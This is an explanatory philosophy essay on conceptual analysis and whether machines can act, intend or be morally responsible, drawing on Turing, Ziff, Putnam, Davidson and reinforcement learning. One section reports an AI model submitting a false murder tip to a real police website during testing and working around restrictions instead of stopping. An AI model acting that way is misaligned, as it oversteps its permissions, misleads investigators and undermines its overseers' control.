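# Conceptual analysis and whether machines can act, intend or be responsible

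## What is conceptual analysis, and what is it asked to settle about machines?

Conceptual analysis is a philosophical method for working out what it takes for something to fall under a concept. A philosopher proposes conditions for, say, knowledge or causation and tests them against real and invented cases. The method is at least as old as Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates asks what courage or piety is and finds fault with each answer, and it dominated much of English-language philosophy in the twentieth century. Philosophers have since applied it to machines. Software now writes and runs programs, buys things and fills in web forms with little supervision, and people say that it decided, tried, lied or was to blame, as they would of a person. Whether such words are literally true of a machine depends partly on what the machine is like and partly on what the words require, which conceptual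 analysis is used to work out.

### How the method works

Lying is an easy concept to practise on because everyone can already use the word. Suppose we define lying as saying something false. A passer-by who misreads a sign and tells a tourist that the museum opens at nine, when it opens at ten, would then be lying, but nobody would call her a liar. The obvious fix is to define lying as saying what you *believe* to be false. Under this definition the passer-by isn't lying, but a man is if he tells a creditor that his account is empty, thinking it has money in it, when his wife emptied it that morning. Most people would say he lied even though his statement was true, but a few would say he only tried to.

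An actor who announces on stage that he has killed the king does not believe it, but he is not lying. The proposed definition of lying therefore needs another condition, that the speaker intends the hearer to believe the statement. Philosophers long treated this version as standard. But suppose a witness swears that he was never in the shop, although the whole courtroom has just watched him there on film. He cannot hope to convince anybody, yet many people call this a lie. A defender of the definition can deny that it is one. Another option is to replace the intention to deceive with a requirement that the speaker *assert* the falsehood, meaning that he puts it forward as true and vouches for it. The witness does this and the actor does not, but the definition then needs an account of assertion.

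Philosophers doing conceptual analysis propose conditions for a concept, look for a counterexample, revise the conditions, and look again. This rarely produces a definition that everyone accepts, and philosophers disagree about how much a verdict on an invented case can prove. What they learn along the way is often more useful than the definition. For example, after a few rounds it is fairly clear that lying depends more on what speakers believe and intend than on whether their words are true. Deciding whether a chatbot can lie therefore requires finding out whether it believes anything.

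Philosophers state their results as necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for a concept if nothing could fall under the concept without meeting it, and sufficient if anything that met it would fall under the concept. Believing one's own statement to be false looks necessary for lying. It is not sufficient, because the actor meets it. A complete analysis of a concept F lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient:

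x is F if and only if x meets C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ.

The formula covers possible cases as well as actual ones, which is why an invented witness can refute it. For the same reason, the fact that two things have always gone together does not show that one is a condition of the other. Until 1997, every player who had beaten a reigning world chess champion in a match was human. Then IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and few people denied that it had won, so being human was not a condition of winning. Much of the philosophy of AI is an argument over whether being alive or conscious is a condition of acting and deserving blame, or has only accompanied them so far.

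Arguments about machines seldom need the complete list of conditions for a concept. To show that no machine can be F, a philosopher needs one necessary condition for being F and a reason why no machine could meet it. To show that some machine is F, she needs a set of sufficient conditions and evidence that the machine meets all of them. The first kind of argument seems to take less work, but it is more open to counterexamples because the necessary condition must hold in every possible case. A single animal, infant or company that is F without meeting the condition is enough to defeat the argument.

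### Three questions about machines

People often confuse three questions. The first is whether a machine could fall under the concept at all, whoever built it and however it worked. This is a question of conceptual possibility, and it is the one that analysis might be able to answer on its own. The second is whether anyone could actually build such a machine, which depends on evidence from physics, engineering and the sciences of the mind. The third is whether any existing system falls under the concept, which requires both an account of the concept and facts about the system.

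In other subjects, it is easy to distinguish what a concept rules out, what the laws of nature rule out, and what simply doesn't exist. The concept of a bachelor rules out a married bachelor. Thermodynamics, rather than the concept of a machine, rules out perpetual motion. A town on Mars is consistent with our concepts and, as far as anyone knows, with the laws of nature, but no such town exists.

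The answers constrain one another only in some directions. If a present system has intentions, then such a system can be built and the concept of intention allows it. If the concept excludes machines, no amount of engineering will produce a machine that intends. But if today's systems lack intentions, the concept may still allow machines to have them, and someone may still build one that does. Nor is the fact that the concept allows it evidence that any existing system has intentions. Two mistakes are common here. One is to argue that "it only predicts the next word, so machines can't intend anything", which draws a conclusion about every possible machine from a contestable description of one kind of system. The other is to conclude that a particular machine is blameworthy because the idea of a blameworthy machine involves no contradiction.

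### Acting, intending and being responsible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. This definition is not very informative, because "act" has a wide sense and a narrow one. In the wide sense, acid acts on metal, and there is agency wherever there are causes and effects. The narrow sense covers intentional actions and what people do by way of them. Suppose you switch on a light and alert a burglar you didn't know was there. You alerted the burglar, but not intentionally. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose work in the 1950s and 1960s shaped the modern debate, explained this by saying that one event can have many descriptions, and that it is an action if it is intentional under at least one of them. Alerting the burglar was your action because the same event was intentional under the description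 "switching on the light". If someone had shoved you against the switch, the event would not have been intentional under any description, so alerting the burglar would not have been your action.

To intend something is to aim at it or to be settled on doing it. A person can intend on Monday to pay a bill on Friday and do nothing about it in between. Philosophers also use a similar word, *intentionality*, for the much broader property of being about something. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, a map is about a town, and a fear of dogs is about dogs, but none of these is an intention. Every intention has intentionality, since it is about the thing to be done, but most things with intentionality are not intentions. The adjective "intentional" is used in both senses. An "intentional action" is one done on purpose, while an "intentional state" is any state that is about something.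 Showing that a computer's internal states are about the world is therefore not enough to show that the computer intends anything.

"Responsible" has even more meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), illustrated them with the story of a sea captain who drank every night of a voyage and lost his ship with everyone else aboard. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety. This is *role responsibility*, a set of duties that came with his position and that he had before anything went wrong. He said the storms were responsible for the loss, which is *causal responsibility*, and a storm can have it as well as a captain. The courts found him *legally responsible*, which made him liable to punishment and to paying damages. He was also *morally responsible* for the deaths, meaning that he was a fitting target of blame. Hart added a further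 sense, which doctors use when they judge that a patient is responsible for his actions because he has the ordinary capacities to understand and control what he is doing.

Machines have long been causally responsible for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and a poor response to early reports all contributed to the accidents. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the case, found it hard to blame any one person, and nobody proposed blaming the machine. Legal and moral responsibility can also differ, since a court may order an owner to pay for damage that the owner could not have prevented.

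Many philosophers think that intention presupposes the ability to act, and that moral responsibility presupposes intention. An intention is an intention to do something, so a being that could do nothing would have nothing to intend. Moral responsibility is ordinarily responsibility for what one has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing sets out three conditions that most accounts of it share, perhaps among others: the person's conduct helped to cause the outcome, she was able to know and consider what might follow, and she was free to choose. A landslide can meet the first condition but not the other two, which seem to require a being that can weigh options and decide what to do.

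Intending cannot simply come after acting in this series, because Anscombe and Davidson treat intentional action as the more basic notion and derive action in general from it. One way round this is to start the series with "minimal agency", the pursuit of goals through one's own behaviour, which requires no reflection or moral understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this notion, due to Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, for simpler kinds of agent that may have no mental representations at all, and treats it as compatible with the standard account of intentional action. The series can then run from minimal agency to intention, with full human action entering at the same stage as intention.

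The series also doesn't imply that people are responsible only for what they intend. People blame a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message, even though he meant no harm. They blame him because he is the kind of being that can form intentions and guide his actions by them, and he failed to do so.

### What an AI agent is

The central component of today's AI agents is a large language model, a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Engineers train it in two stages. During pretraining, the network processes a very large body of writing, and at each step an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. During reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, such as answers,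 computer programs or long sequences of steps in a task, and people, another model or an automatic check score them. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because this second stage fits the model to what scores well, and not only to what people have written, "it only predicts the next word" is a contestable description of the finished model.

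Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The program gives the model a text containing the task, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a web browser. When the model's output includes a request to use a tool, for example to open a page or type words in a box, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit. The model's parameters normally stay fixed throughout, so the system carries information between steps in the accumulated text or in files it has saved. Calling a system an "AI agent" in this sense doesn't settle whether it is an agent in a philosopher's sense. It also doesn't settle what "the system" refers to, which may be the model, which can serve thousands of users at once, or a single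 run of the loop.

### The false tip

Claude Haiku 4.5 is an AI model from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes it as a "hybrid reasoning large language model", which can either answer straight away or write out some reasoning first, and as particularly effective at coding and using a computer. On 18 July 2026 it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

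The case became public on 9 October with Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts incidents into four groups, one of which is Claude "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) identifies the site as PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com and reports that the model was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story on the website of the radio station 102.5 The Bone, reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, entering personal details, buying things or sending anything "destructive". The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

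The model wrote on the form that it might have information about the case. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description," near the street that the page named, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the page contained no description. The police could not have got in touch, because the model left out any name or contact details, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026).

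The tip was marked as spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called "unacceptable", according to 102.5 The Bone. Anthropic judged that the incidents it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact", switched off live internet access for its internal tests and began changing its training. It attributed most of the incidents to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip does not fit that label well, because no restriction was clearly in the way. Whether a made-up lead in a murder case counts as "destructive" is also a question about what that word covers.

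Claude Haiku 4.5 affected the world when it gave the police false information, but that doesn't show that it acted, since acid has effects too. On Anscombe and Davidson's view, giving the false information was its action only if what it did was intentional under some description. The obvious candidate is "performing an example task", which would play the same role as "switching on the light" in the burglar story. On a minimal account of agency, all that matters is whether the behaviour served a goal, and whether that goal belonged to the system or to the people who set the task.

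It is unclear whether the system intended to mislead anyone. Its message was about a street and a murder, but any legible message is about something, so this doesn't show what the system aimed to do, if anything. It may have aimed to make a police officer believe a falsehood. It may have aimed to complete a form, with no aim that concerned the police. Or it may have had no aim and produced the sort of sentence that usually goes in such a box. The word "unintended" in Anthropic's title doesn't help, because it means that the company did not intend these things.

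The machine was causally responsible for the submission, as were the people who chose the task and wrote the instructions. The police treated role responsibility as the company's when they said that technology companies must prevent such submissions. Legal responsibility would depend on statutes, and offences of false reporting generally require that someone knew the report was false, which again raises questions about the mind. Anthropic's phrase "when it should not have" need not imply that the machine was morally responsible, since we can also say that brakes should not have failed without blaming them.

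If the answer about moral responsibility is no, the reason matters. The concept may exclude machines as such, in which case the answer will be the same for every later model, however capable, unless people decide to change the concept. Or this model may have lacked something that another machine could have, such as a grasp of what a false lead can do to a murder inquiry and to the victim's family. In that case someone has to say what was missing and how to tell whether a machine has it.

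## Can the meaning of our words rule a thinking or feeling machine in or out?

If the concept of feeling excludes machines simply because they are machines, we can know that Claude Haiku 4.5, or any later model, feels nothing without examining it. Some philosophers argued in the 1950s that the concept does exclude them, and the dispute that followed was the first thorough test of conceptual analysis on machines, nearly all of them imaginary. The philosophers mostly debated thought, feeling and consciousness, and discussed action only in passing.

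### Turing's Gallup poll

The mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, opened his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He refused to define "machine" and "think" by their normal use, because the question's meaning and its answer would then have to come from a survey such as a Gallup poll, which he called absurd.

Usage could settle what counts as thinking and still leave open whether any machine thinks. Similarly, a survey might tell us what people mean by "planet", but not how many planets circle a distant star. An analyst can also study usage without a survey, by drawing on what she knows as a speaker of the language. For example, she can tell that a passer-by who gives the wrong opening time by mistake isn't lying, although philosophers have since run surveys to check how many other speakers agree with such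 judgments.

Later in his paper, Turing analyzed the word "machine" himself. He wanted it to cover anything engineers might build by any technique, including devices whose workings they could not describe, but to exclude people born in the usual way. He considered requiring that the engineers all be of one sex, but realized that somebody might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and that we would hardly call this constructing a thinking machine. So he gave up the general definition and restricted the question to digital computers.

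Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He granted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours and so play badly, but said that this need not trouble us if some machine plays well. He therefore meant playing well to be a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. He did not argue that it is sufficient for thinking in the ordinary sense, because he thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

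Even so, he predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. They might do so because they had found out what machines can do, or because the meaning of "think" had become looser. If only the meaning had changed, someone who said in 2000 that machines think would not be disagreeing with someone who denied it in 1950. Mays (1952), in *Can Machines Think?*, proposed dropping the word "machine", with its "emotional overtones of clanging metal", for something neutral such as "artifice", because devices that do logic and mathematics are so unlike steam engines and looms. A new noun might remove a prejudice, but we would still have to ask whether these devices can think.

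The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that if you could know that a machine thinks only by being the machine, you could not know that any other person thinks either. In practice we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected most people to extend it to a machine that could defend its sonnet line by line in an oral examination. This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty. But other people resemble us in much more than conversation. They are born, eat, grow and die as we do, and a philosopher who thinks these similarities matter can believe what other people tell her about their feelings and still doubt the machine.

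### Ziff's argument from life

The American philosopher Paul Ziff thought it mattered a great deal. His short paper *The Feelings of Robots*, which appeared in the journal *Analysis* in January 1959, rests on two premises:

1. Only living things can literally have feelings.
2. Robots are mechanisms, and mechanisms are not living things.
3. So robots cannot literally have feelings.

Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, quotes Ziff and defends his conclusion. He explains that Ziff's first premise is a claim about language. In Ziff's view, "the robot feels tired" contradicts itself because "robot" refers to something lifeless and "feels tired" goes only with expressions for living creatures. How hard or expensive it would be to build a feeling robot is therefore irrelevant. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" Debate*, likewise argues that later progress in AI does not refute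 Ziff, because he assumed nothing about any particular technology.

Ziff also argued that a robot's behaviour is evidence about its maker. An engineer could build one that acted exhausted after lifting a feather, or cried out when someone stroked it, so we cannot infer tiredness or pain from what it does. He also claimed that robots would not literally reason, borrow things or apologise, though they might calculate, take things and say the words of an apology.

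*Analysis* printed two replies that April, J.J.C. Smart's *Professor Ziff on Robots* and his brother Ninian's *Robots Incorporated*. J.J.C. Smart, who argued in the same year that sensations are processes in the brain, opposed Ziff's thesis. Since the argument is valid, an opponent has to reject one of the premises, and which one is easier to reject depends on what "living" means. Long follows the biology textbooks, which count a thing as living if it has enough of the features on a list that includes cells, nutrition, growth, reproduction and DNA. If life requires cells and DNA, robots are not alive, but then it is hard to believe that the meaning of "pain" restricts it to living things, because people used the word correctly for centuries before anyone had heard of DNA. If life requires only that a thing maintain itself, grow and reproduce, the link between life and feeling is more plausible,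 but an engineer might build a robot that does all three.

Michael Scriven defended the life requirement in 1953, six years before Ziff, and later took it back. In an example he used in 1960, recorded by Long, engineers design a robot that cannot utter a falsehood, feed it the great works of literature, and ask whether it has feelings like the ones described there. If it answers yes, Scriven thought, we have as much reason to believe that it understands the question as we have with other people. But although engineers could perhaps stop a robot from stating what it classes as false, they could not stop it from making false statements about its own feelings without already knowing whether it had any.

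Long's own defence relies less on grammar. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that we cannot see how a stone could have sensations, but that the difficulty vanishes when we look at a wriggling fly. Long imagines a battery-powered beetle that crawls just as realistically. He says its movements no longer suggest a mind once we know what it is, because the fly's wriggling was significant to us through our knowledge that flies need to escape, feed and move about. In his view, a living creature's behaviour grows out of its own needs and interests, while a robot's behaviour serves the needs of its designer.

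Two cases from the philosopher William Lycan challenge this view. Hubert is a human being whom scientists assemble from synthetic human cells. Long accepts that Hubert has a mind, provided that he grows and functions as an organism, so Long does not rule robots out merely because they are man-made. Henrietta is an ordinary woman with a disease of the nervous system, whose surgeons replace her neurons with microchips one by one until none are left. She goes on talking, judging and reporting her experiences exactly as before. Long allows that she may still have a mind while most of her body is organic. But if the surgeons replaced the rest too, he thinks the result might well be "cold and dead inside", because it would no longer have a genuine interest in food, air, relatives or friends. He may be right about food and air, but no longer needing food would not give Henrietta a reason to stop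 caring about her relatives or friends. If she did stop, something other than the loss of her organs would have to explain why.

### The appeal to paradigm cases

When Ziff was writing, many English-speaking philosophers expected ordinary usage to settle philosophical questions. They often relied on the *paradigm-case argument*, which holds that if people regularly apply a word to some cases and withhold it from others, the word has a meaning and the standard cases must be genuine instances of it. Antony Flew used it to defend free will. He argued that we learn what "of his own free will" means from cases like that of a young man who marries the girl he wants to marry, under no pressure from anyone, so a sceptic who says that nobody ever acts freely must be misusing the phrase.

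Applied to thinking, the argument might reassure someone who doubted that people think, but it is little help with machines, because a paradigm shows where a word certainly applies, not where it stops applying. The fact that all the paradigms of feeling in 1959 were alive does not show that only living things can feel. Every winner of a match against a reigning world chess champion was also alive until Deep Blue won one.

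The argument fell from favour for a more general reason, which is that examples can teach us to use a word without having the properties the word implies. Ian Hacking parodied the argument as the claim that free will exists because we learned the expression from examples, and the examples exist. A seventeenth-century child could have learned the word "witch" by having certain neighbours pointed out to her, but none of them had made a pact with the devil, though the word implied that they had. If the argument worked, machines would think as soon as Turing's prediction about usage came true, because children would then learn the word "thinking" partly from people talking about computers, and that would make computers paradigm thinkers.

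### Putnam's robot

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher then at MIT, criticized the arguments on both sides in *Robots* (Putnam, 1964), a paper for a symposium in December 1964. He says that his real concern is how we should talk about human beings, and that robots interest him as a borderline case that might clarify the human one.

Putnam had already imagined a community of robots that speak English, do science and know nothing about how they are made. When one of them sees something red, an internal switch called flip-flop 72 turns on, and the robot says that the thing looks red. After centuries of research, the robots discover the switch. Some of their philosophers say that seeing red *is* having flip-flop 72 on. Others object that the two expressions differ in meaning, since a robot can know that something looks red to it without having heard of flip-flops. Human philosophers had used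 the same premise to argue that sensations are not brain states. Putnam argues that if the argument works for people, it also works for robots, so it cannot reveal anything special about human minds.

In the 1964 paper, Putnam imagines a robot, Oscar, that is *psychologically isomorphic* to a human being, meaning that the same psychological laws hold for both. Oscar has states that are related to one another, and to what he senses and does, in the same way that our beliefs, preferences and sensations are, although different parts realise them. He need not behave like any particular person, since two people can obey the same laws and behave differently. Having a psychology in this sense is also not the same as being conscious. Claude Shannon had built mechanical mice to model a theory of conditioning, and nobody thought they were conscious. Putnam also assumes that physics and chemistry could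 in principle explain all human movements, so being a physical system does not set Oscar apart from us.

The phonograph-record argument is that Oscar only plays back behaviour as a record plays music, so when he makes a joke we are enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam answers that this fits a robot with a library of stored routines, which could never learn anything its programmer did not know and so would not be isomorphic to a human. But Oscar might start out as helpless as a baby and pick up our culture from the people who raise him. His programmer would then have invented a system that can produce jokes, not the jokes themselves. The reprogramming argument is that Oscar has no character of his own because someone could reverse his personality at any time by reprogramming him. Putnam answers that if Oscar is isomorphic to a human, engineers can reprogram him only as far as surgeons could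 reprogram one of us. And a criminal turned into a good citizen by a brain operation would still be a person, as long as he could still learn and change.

Putnam thinks all such arguments share a further defect. They depend on the fact that Oscar is an artefact whose behaviour someone designed in advance. As far as we know, human beings are not artefacts, but this is not part of the concept of a human being. If we found out that superintelligent creators had made us and foreseen every word we say, it would follow from these arguments that we had never been conscious.

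The arguments that Oscar *must* be conscious also fail. Suppose that seeing red involves brain process P₁ in humans and a corresponding state, P₂, in Oscar. Oscar lacks the sensation if it is identified with P₁ but has it if it is identified with "P₁ or P₂", and the theory that sensations are physical states does not settle which identification is correct. On another theory, words like "anger" get their meaning from their place in an everyday theory of behaviour, which would apply to Oscar as well as to us. Putnam objects that a theory can turn out false, so if "pain" were a term in one, it would make sense to say "I think I have a severe pain, but I'm not sure", on the ground that research might show that there is no such thing as pain. He also thinks that our practice of reporting our own pains partly fixes the meaning of "pain".

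Putnam then turns to an argument that Ziff had put to him in conversation. If we found that a plant was full of gears and vacuum tubes, we would stop calling it a plant, however well it grew. Ziff concludes that structure, not behaviour, decides what is alive, and that Oscar has the wrong structure. Putnam replies that structure matters so much for plants because plants do so little. With something that acts like an animal or a person, the way its behaviour is organised matters too. On Ziff's view, if engineers built two robots to the same psychological design, one out of metal and one out of soft, protoplasm-like stuff, English might oblige us to call the soft one conscious and the metal one a mere machine. This goes against Putnam's sense of the language. He adds that we can imagine a robot in love or mad with power but cannot imagine a married bachelor, so "Oscar is alive" may be false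 but does not contradict itself. This last step is weaker than the rest. In reply to a similar remark by Daniel Dennett, Long says that children pretend dolls have minds, but that pretending a lifeless thing has a mind is different from coherently conceiving of it as having one.

### A decision or a discovery?

Putnam also rejects the common conclusion that Oscar may or may not be conscious and that we can never find out which. He imagines the robots building robots of their own, which he calls ROBOTS and which the first robots regard as mere machines. A robot philosopher can picture what it would be like to be a ROBOT, so he concludes that ROBOTS may or may not have sensations and that no robot will ever know. Putnam thinks that we can see from outside that the robot philosopher is mistaken. The robots already know everything about how ROBOTS are built and how their psychology works, and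 we have no reason to believe in a further, hidden property. The robots only have to decide whether to treat ROBOTS as fellow members of their linguistic community. If they do, they can find out whether a given ROBOT is conscious in the same way as they find out about each other. Until they decide, "ROBOTS are conscious" is neither true nor false.

Putnam says that we are in the same position with Oscar, and that whether he is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". Putnam preferred to count robots as conscious, because excluding them for having hard bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating between people by skin colour.

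That comparison is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. Discrimination by skin colour was wrong because its victims could suffer, whether or not anyone had decided to recognise it. If whether Oscar suffers is something we decide rather than discover, then refusing to count him cannot wrong him in that way.

The story of the ROBOTS is also less neutral than it looks. We find it obvious that nothing is hidden from the robot philosopher because Putnam describes the robots from outside, in terms of switches and functions, and puts their "sensations" in quotation marks throughout. A person with toothache will say that her word "pain" refers to something that no such description mentions. She may be mistaken, but the story does not show that she is, because it leaves out her kind of evidence. By 1967 Putnam had changed his position and was defending the hypothesis that pain is a state of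 a creature's functional organisation, which would make it simply true that Oscar can be in pain. He later gave up that hypothesis too.

The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) offers a more modest version of the idea. It discusses whether a robot without sensations that talks as usefully as C-3PO in *Star Wars* could mean what it said. On this account, we can choose to use "means what it says" so that it requires feelings. But words get their meaning from how they fit into a large network that connects them to things in the world, and whether the robot's words are connected in the right way is a question of fact that we can't settle by choosing how to use a phrase. In Oscar's case, this leaves us a choice about the word "conscious" only if there is no underlying fact that we care about more than the word.

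At the symposium Rogers Albritton replied to Putnam with *Mere Robots and Others*. He began from Wittgenstein's remark that his attitude towards another human being is "an attitude towards a soul", not an *opinion* that the person has one. Albritton thought something like this was right, and so was Putnam's main lesson about other minds. But he found Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". He doubted that we have the kind of psychology a robot could share in Putnam's sense, and thought it neither clear nor plausible that every psychological explanation has a physical one running alongside it. Even if he granted both points, he said, we might accept an incessantly talking robot as one of us, but "helplessly", and he was not sure what accepting it would amount to.

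"Helplessly" is a good word for what would probably happen, since no one would be deciding it. Oswald Hanfling imagined a respected colleague, Edward, who reveals after years of friendship that he is artificial, and argued that we would not take back what we had said about his feelings. Long suspects that we would, if Edward showed us how easily he can be taken apart. Long concedes that long acquaintance with such machines might lead people to stretch the concept of a mind, but they might instead use the old words in a secondary sense, as a child does when she says that her doll is in pain and pretends to give it aspirin. The test of whether people had really extended the concept to Edward would be whether they called a doctor, or at least an engineer, and felt that they owed him that help.

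### From feeling to acting and blame

Ziff's examples of borrowing and apologising already concern action. By his reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 may have sent the Philadelphia police a report without literally reporting anything. He would need the premise that only living things can act, which is harder to defend than the premise that only living things can feel, because banks borrow money and airlines apologise, and neither is an organism. Ziff could reply that companies act only through living people, but the bank, not the clerk who signed for the money, owes it.

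Putnam's answers to the phonograph-record and reprogramming arguments apply only in part to language models. A language model does not store a library of replies, and its makers often cannot predict what it will write, so the comparison with a record fails for much the same reason as it did with Oscar. But unpredictability does not show that a model acts, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too. The reprogramming argument is stronger against today's systems than it was against Oscar, because engineers can change what a model does, by retraining it or rewriting its instructions, far more easily than anyone could change a person. Putnam's defence of Oscar also relied on the assumption that Oscar matched a human being in psychological organisation, which we are not entitled to assume about Claude Haiku 4.5.

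The claim that there is nothing to discover is less convincing for action than for consciousness. If we knew completely how Oscar is organised, we would know what he pursues, how he chooses means, and when he gives up, which is enough to settle whether he has minimal agency. Intention is less clear. Putnam thought Oscar's "knowing" might not be real knowing if Oscar is not conscious, and someone could say the same about his intending.

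Blame, on the other hand, is something people do to one another, and to blame someone is partly to treat him as a member of the community who can be asked to explain himself. Putnam's talk of a decision seems more natural here. But deciding to blame a landslide would not make it a fitting target. If blame is fitting only for a being that can feel guilt, we have to know whether Oscar feels anything before we can know whether to blame him.

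## What would a machine need in order to act?

When a woman raises her hand to greet a friend, she does something, but if a researcher makes the same hand go up with a magnetic pulse to her brain, the movement is something that happens to her. Wong uses this contrast in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) to introduce the problem of action, which is how to tell which of an agent's movements are its actions. Philosophers working on this problem have usually had healthy adults in mind, and nobody doubts that healthy adults can act. With a machine, we also have to ask whether it can act at all.

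Being able to tell a machine's normal outputs from its faults doesn't settle whether it can act, since a toaster also has both. Wong grants that we could distinguish an output a system learned to produce from one caused by a circuit glitch, but says this would not show that the system is active in any substantial sense.

### Caused in the right way

On Davidson's view, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. It is intentional when the agent has a *pro-attitude* (Davidson's term for wanting something, valuing it or feeling bound to do it) and a belief that acting in a certain way would bring that thing about, and the two together cause the action. A cook puts spice in a stew because he wants it to taste better and believes the spice will help. He need not think about this as he reaches for the jar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Davidson required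 only that the cook would have reasoned this way if he had been aware of his attitudes at the time. A machine would therefore not have to deliberate consciously to act, but it would need beliefs and pro-attitudes that cause what it does.

Davidson himself saw a problem with requiring only that the attitudes cause the movement. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His pro-attitude and belief caused the very movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he did not let go on purpose, or do anything at all. Davidson concluded that the attitudes must cause the movement "in the right way", and philosophers call the wrong ways *deviant causal chains*.

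In an example from Roderick Chisholm, the causal chain goes wrong later. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Unlike the climber, the nephew was acting, since he was driving the car, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

One natural proposal is that the attitudes must guide the movement and not merely set it off. If the climber had been letting go on purpose and had noticed that the other man's rope was tangled round his own leg, he would have held on, whereas his nervousness would have loosened his grip anyway. But it is hard to say how much guidance an action needs, or what kind, without relying on the idea of control that the account was meant to explain. Davidson became pessimistic about finding an answer and suggested treating his conditions as necessary but not sufficient. Alvin Goldman thought the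 answer would have to come from empirical research, and others have continued to propose philosophical solutions.

Machines raise the same difficulty. Suppose an AI agent is asked to free disk space and writes a plan to delete an old folder. The plan is so long that it fills the disk, which sets off an automatic clean-up that happens to delete the folder. The plan caused what it described, but the agent did not delete the folder. So if an engineer finds a representation of a goal inside a model and shows that it causes an output, she has not yet shown that the model is acting on that goal. She would also have to vary the circumstances and see whether the output changes in ways that would still help achieve the goal.

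Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which ruled out dogs but would not by itself rule out a chatbot. Many of his successors require internal states with the right content instead of language, and philosophers dispute whether any machine has such states.

### Goals without beliefs

A bacterium that swims away from poison seems to be doing something, though few people think it has beliefs. Barandiaran and his colleagues proposed the notion of minimal agency in 2009 with such organisms in mind. In their account, an agent must do more than pursue goals through its own behaviour. It must be a distinct unit, be the source of its interactions with its surroundings, and regulate those interactions by a norm that arises from keeping itself alive. They concluded that artificial systems did not have even minimal agency. Some philosophers set aside the question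 of whether goals must arise from a need to survive, and look instead at what a system has learned to do.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske counted a bird's learned pecking as an action. The bird pecks at a red pellet, likes the taste, and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in a certain state, because that state goes along with red pellets. A thermostat also has an internal state that goes along with low temperature and switches on the heating. But the manufacturer connected that state to the heating, so on Dretske's view the thermostat does not act.

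In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, assigns photographs to one of a thousand categories. Its engineers trained it by *supervised learning*, in which an algorithm adjusts the network to bring its answer for each photograph closer to the correct label. AlexNet developed internal patterns that correlate with pandas, and it learned to output "panda" in response to them because of that correlation. It therefore meets Dretske's conditions, yet it does not seem to be trying to achieve anything.

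Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games by *reinforcement learning*. DQN received the picture on the screen and the changes in the score, but never the correct move. Its moves also affected what appeared on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's answer about one photograph had no effect on which photograph came next. To score well, DQN had to make moves that earned nothing immediately but led to points later. It did this by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward it could expect from taking action a in situation s. After each move, an algorithm shifted the estimate in the direction of this quantity:

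R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose picking up a key earns nothing, but opening a door with it earns 100 points. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the algorithm moves each estimate by half the quantity above. When the system first opens the door, the quantity is 100, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 50. The next time it picks up the key, the quantity is 0 + 0.9 × 50 − 0 = 45, so its estimate for picking up the key rises to 22.5. The system now tends to pick up the key because the key leads to the reward for opening the door.

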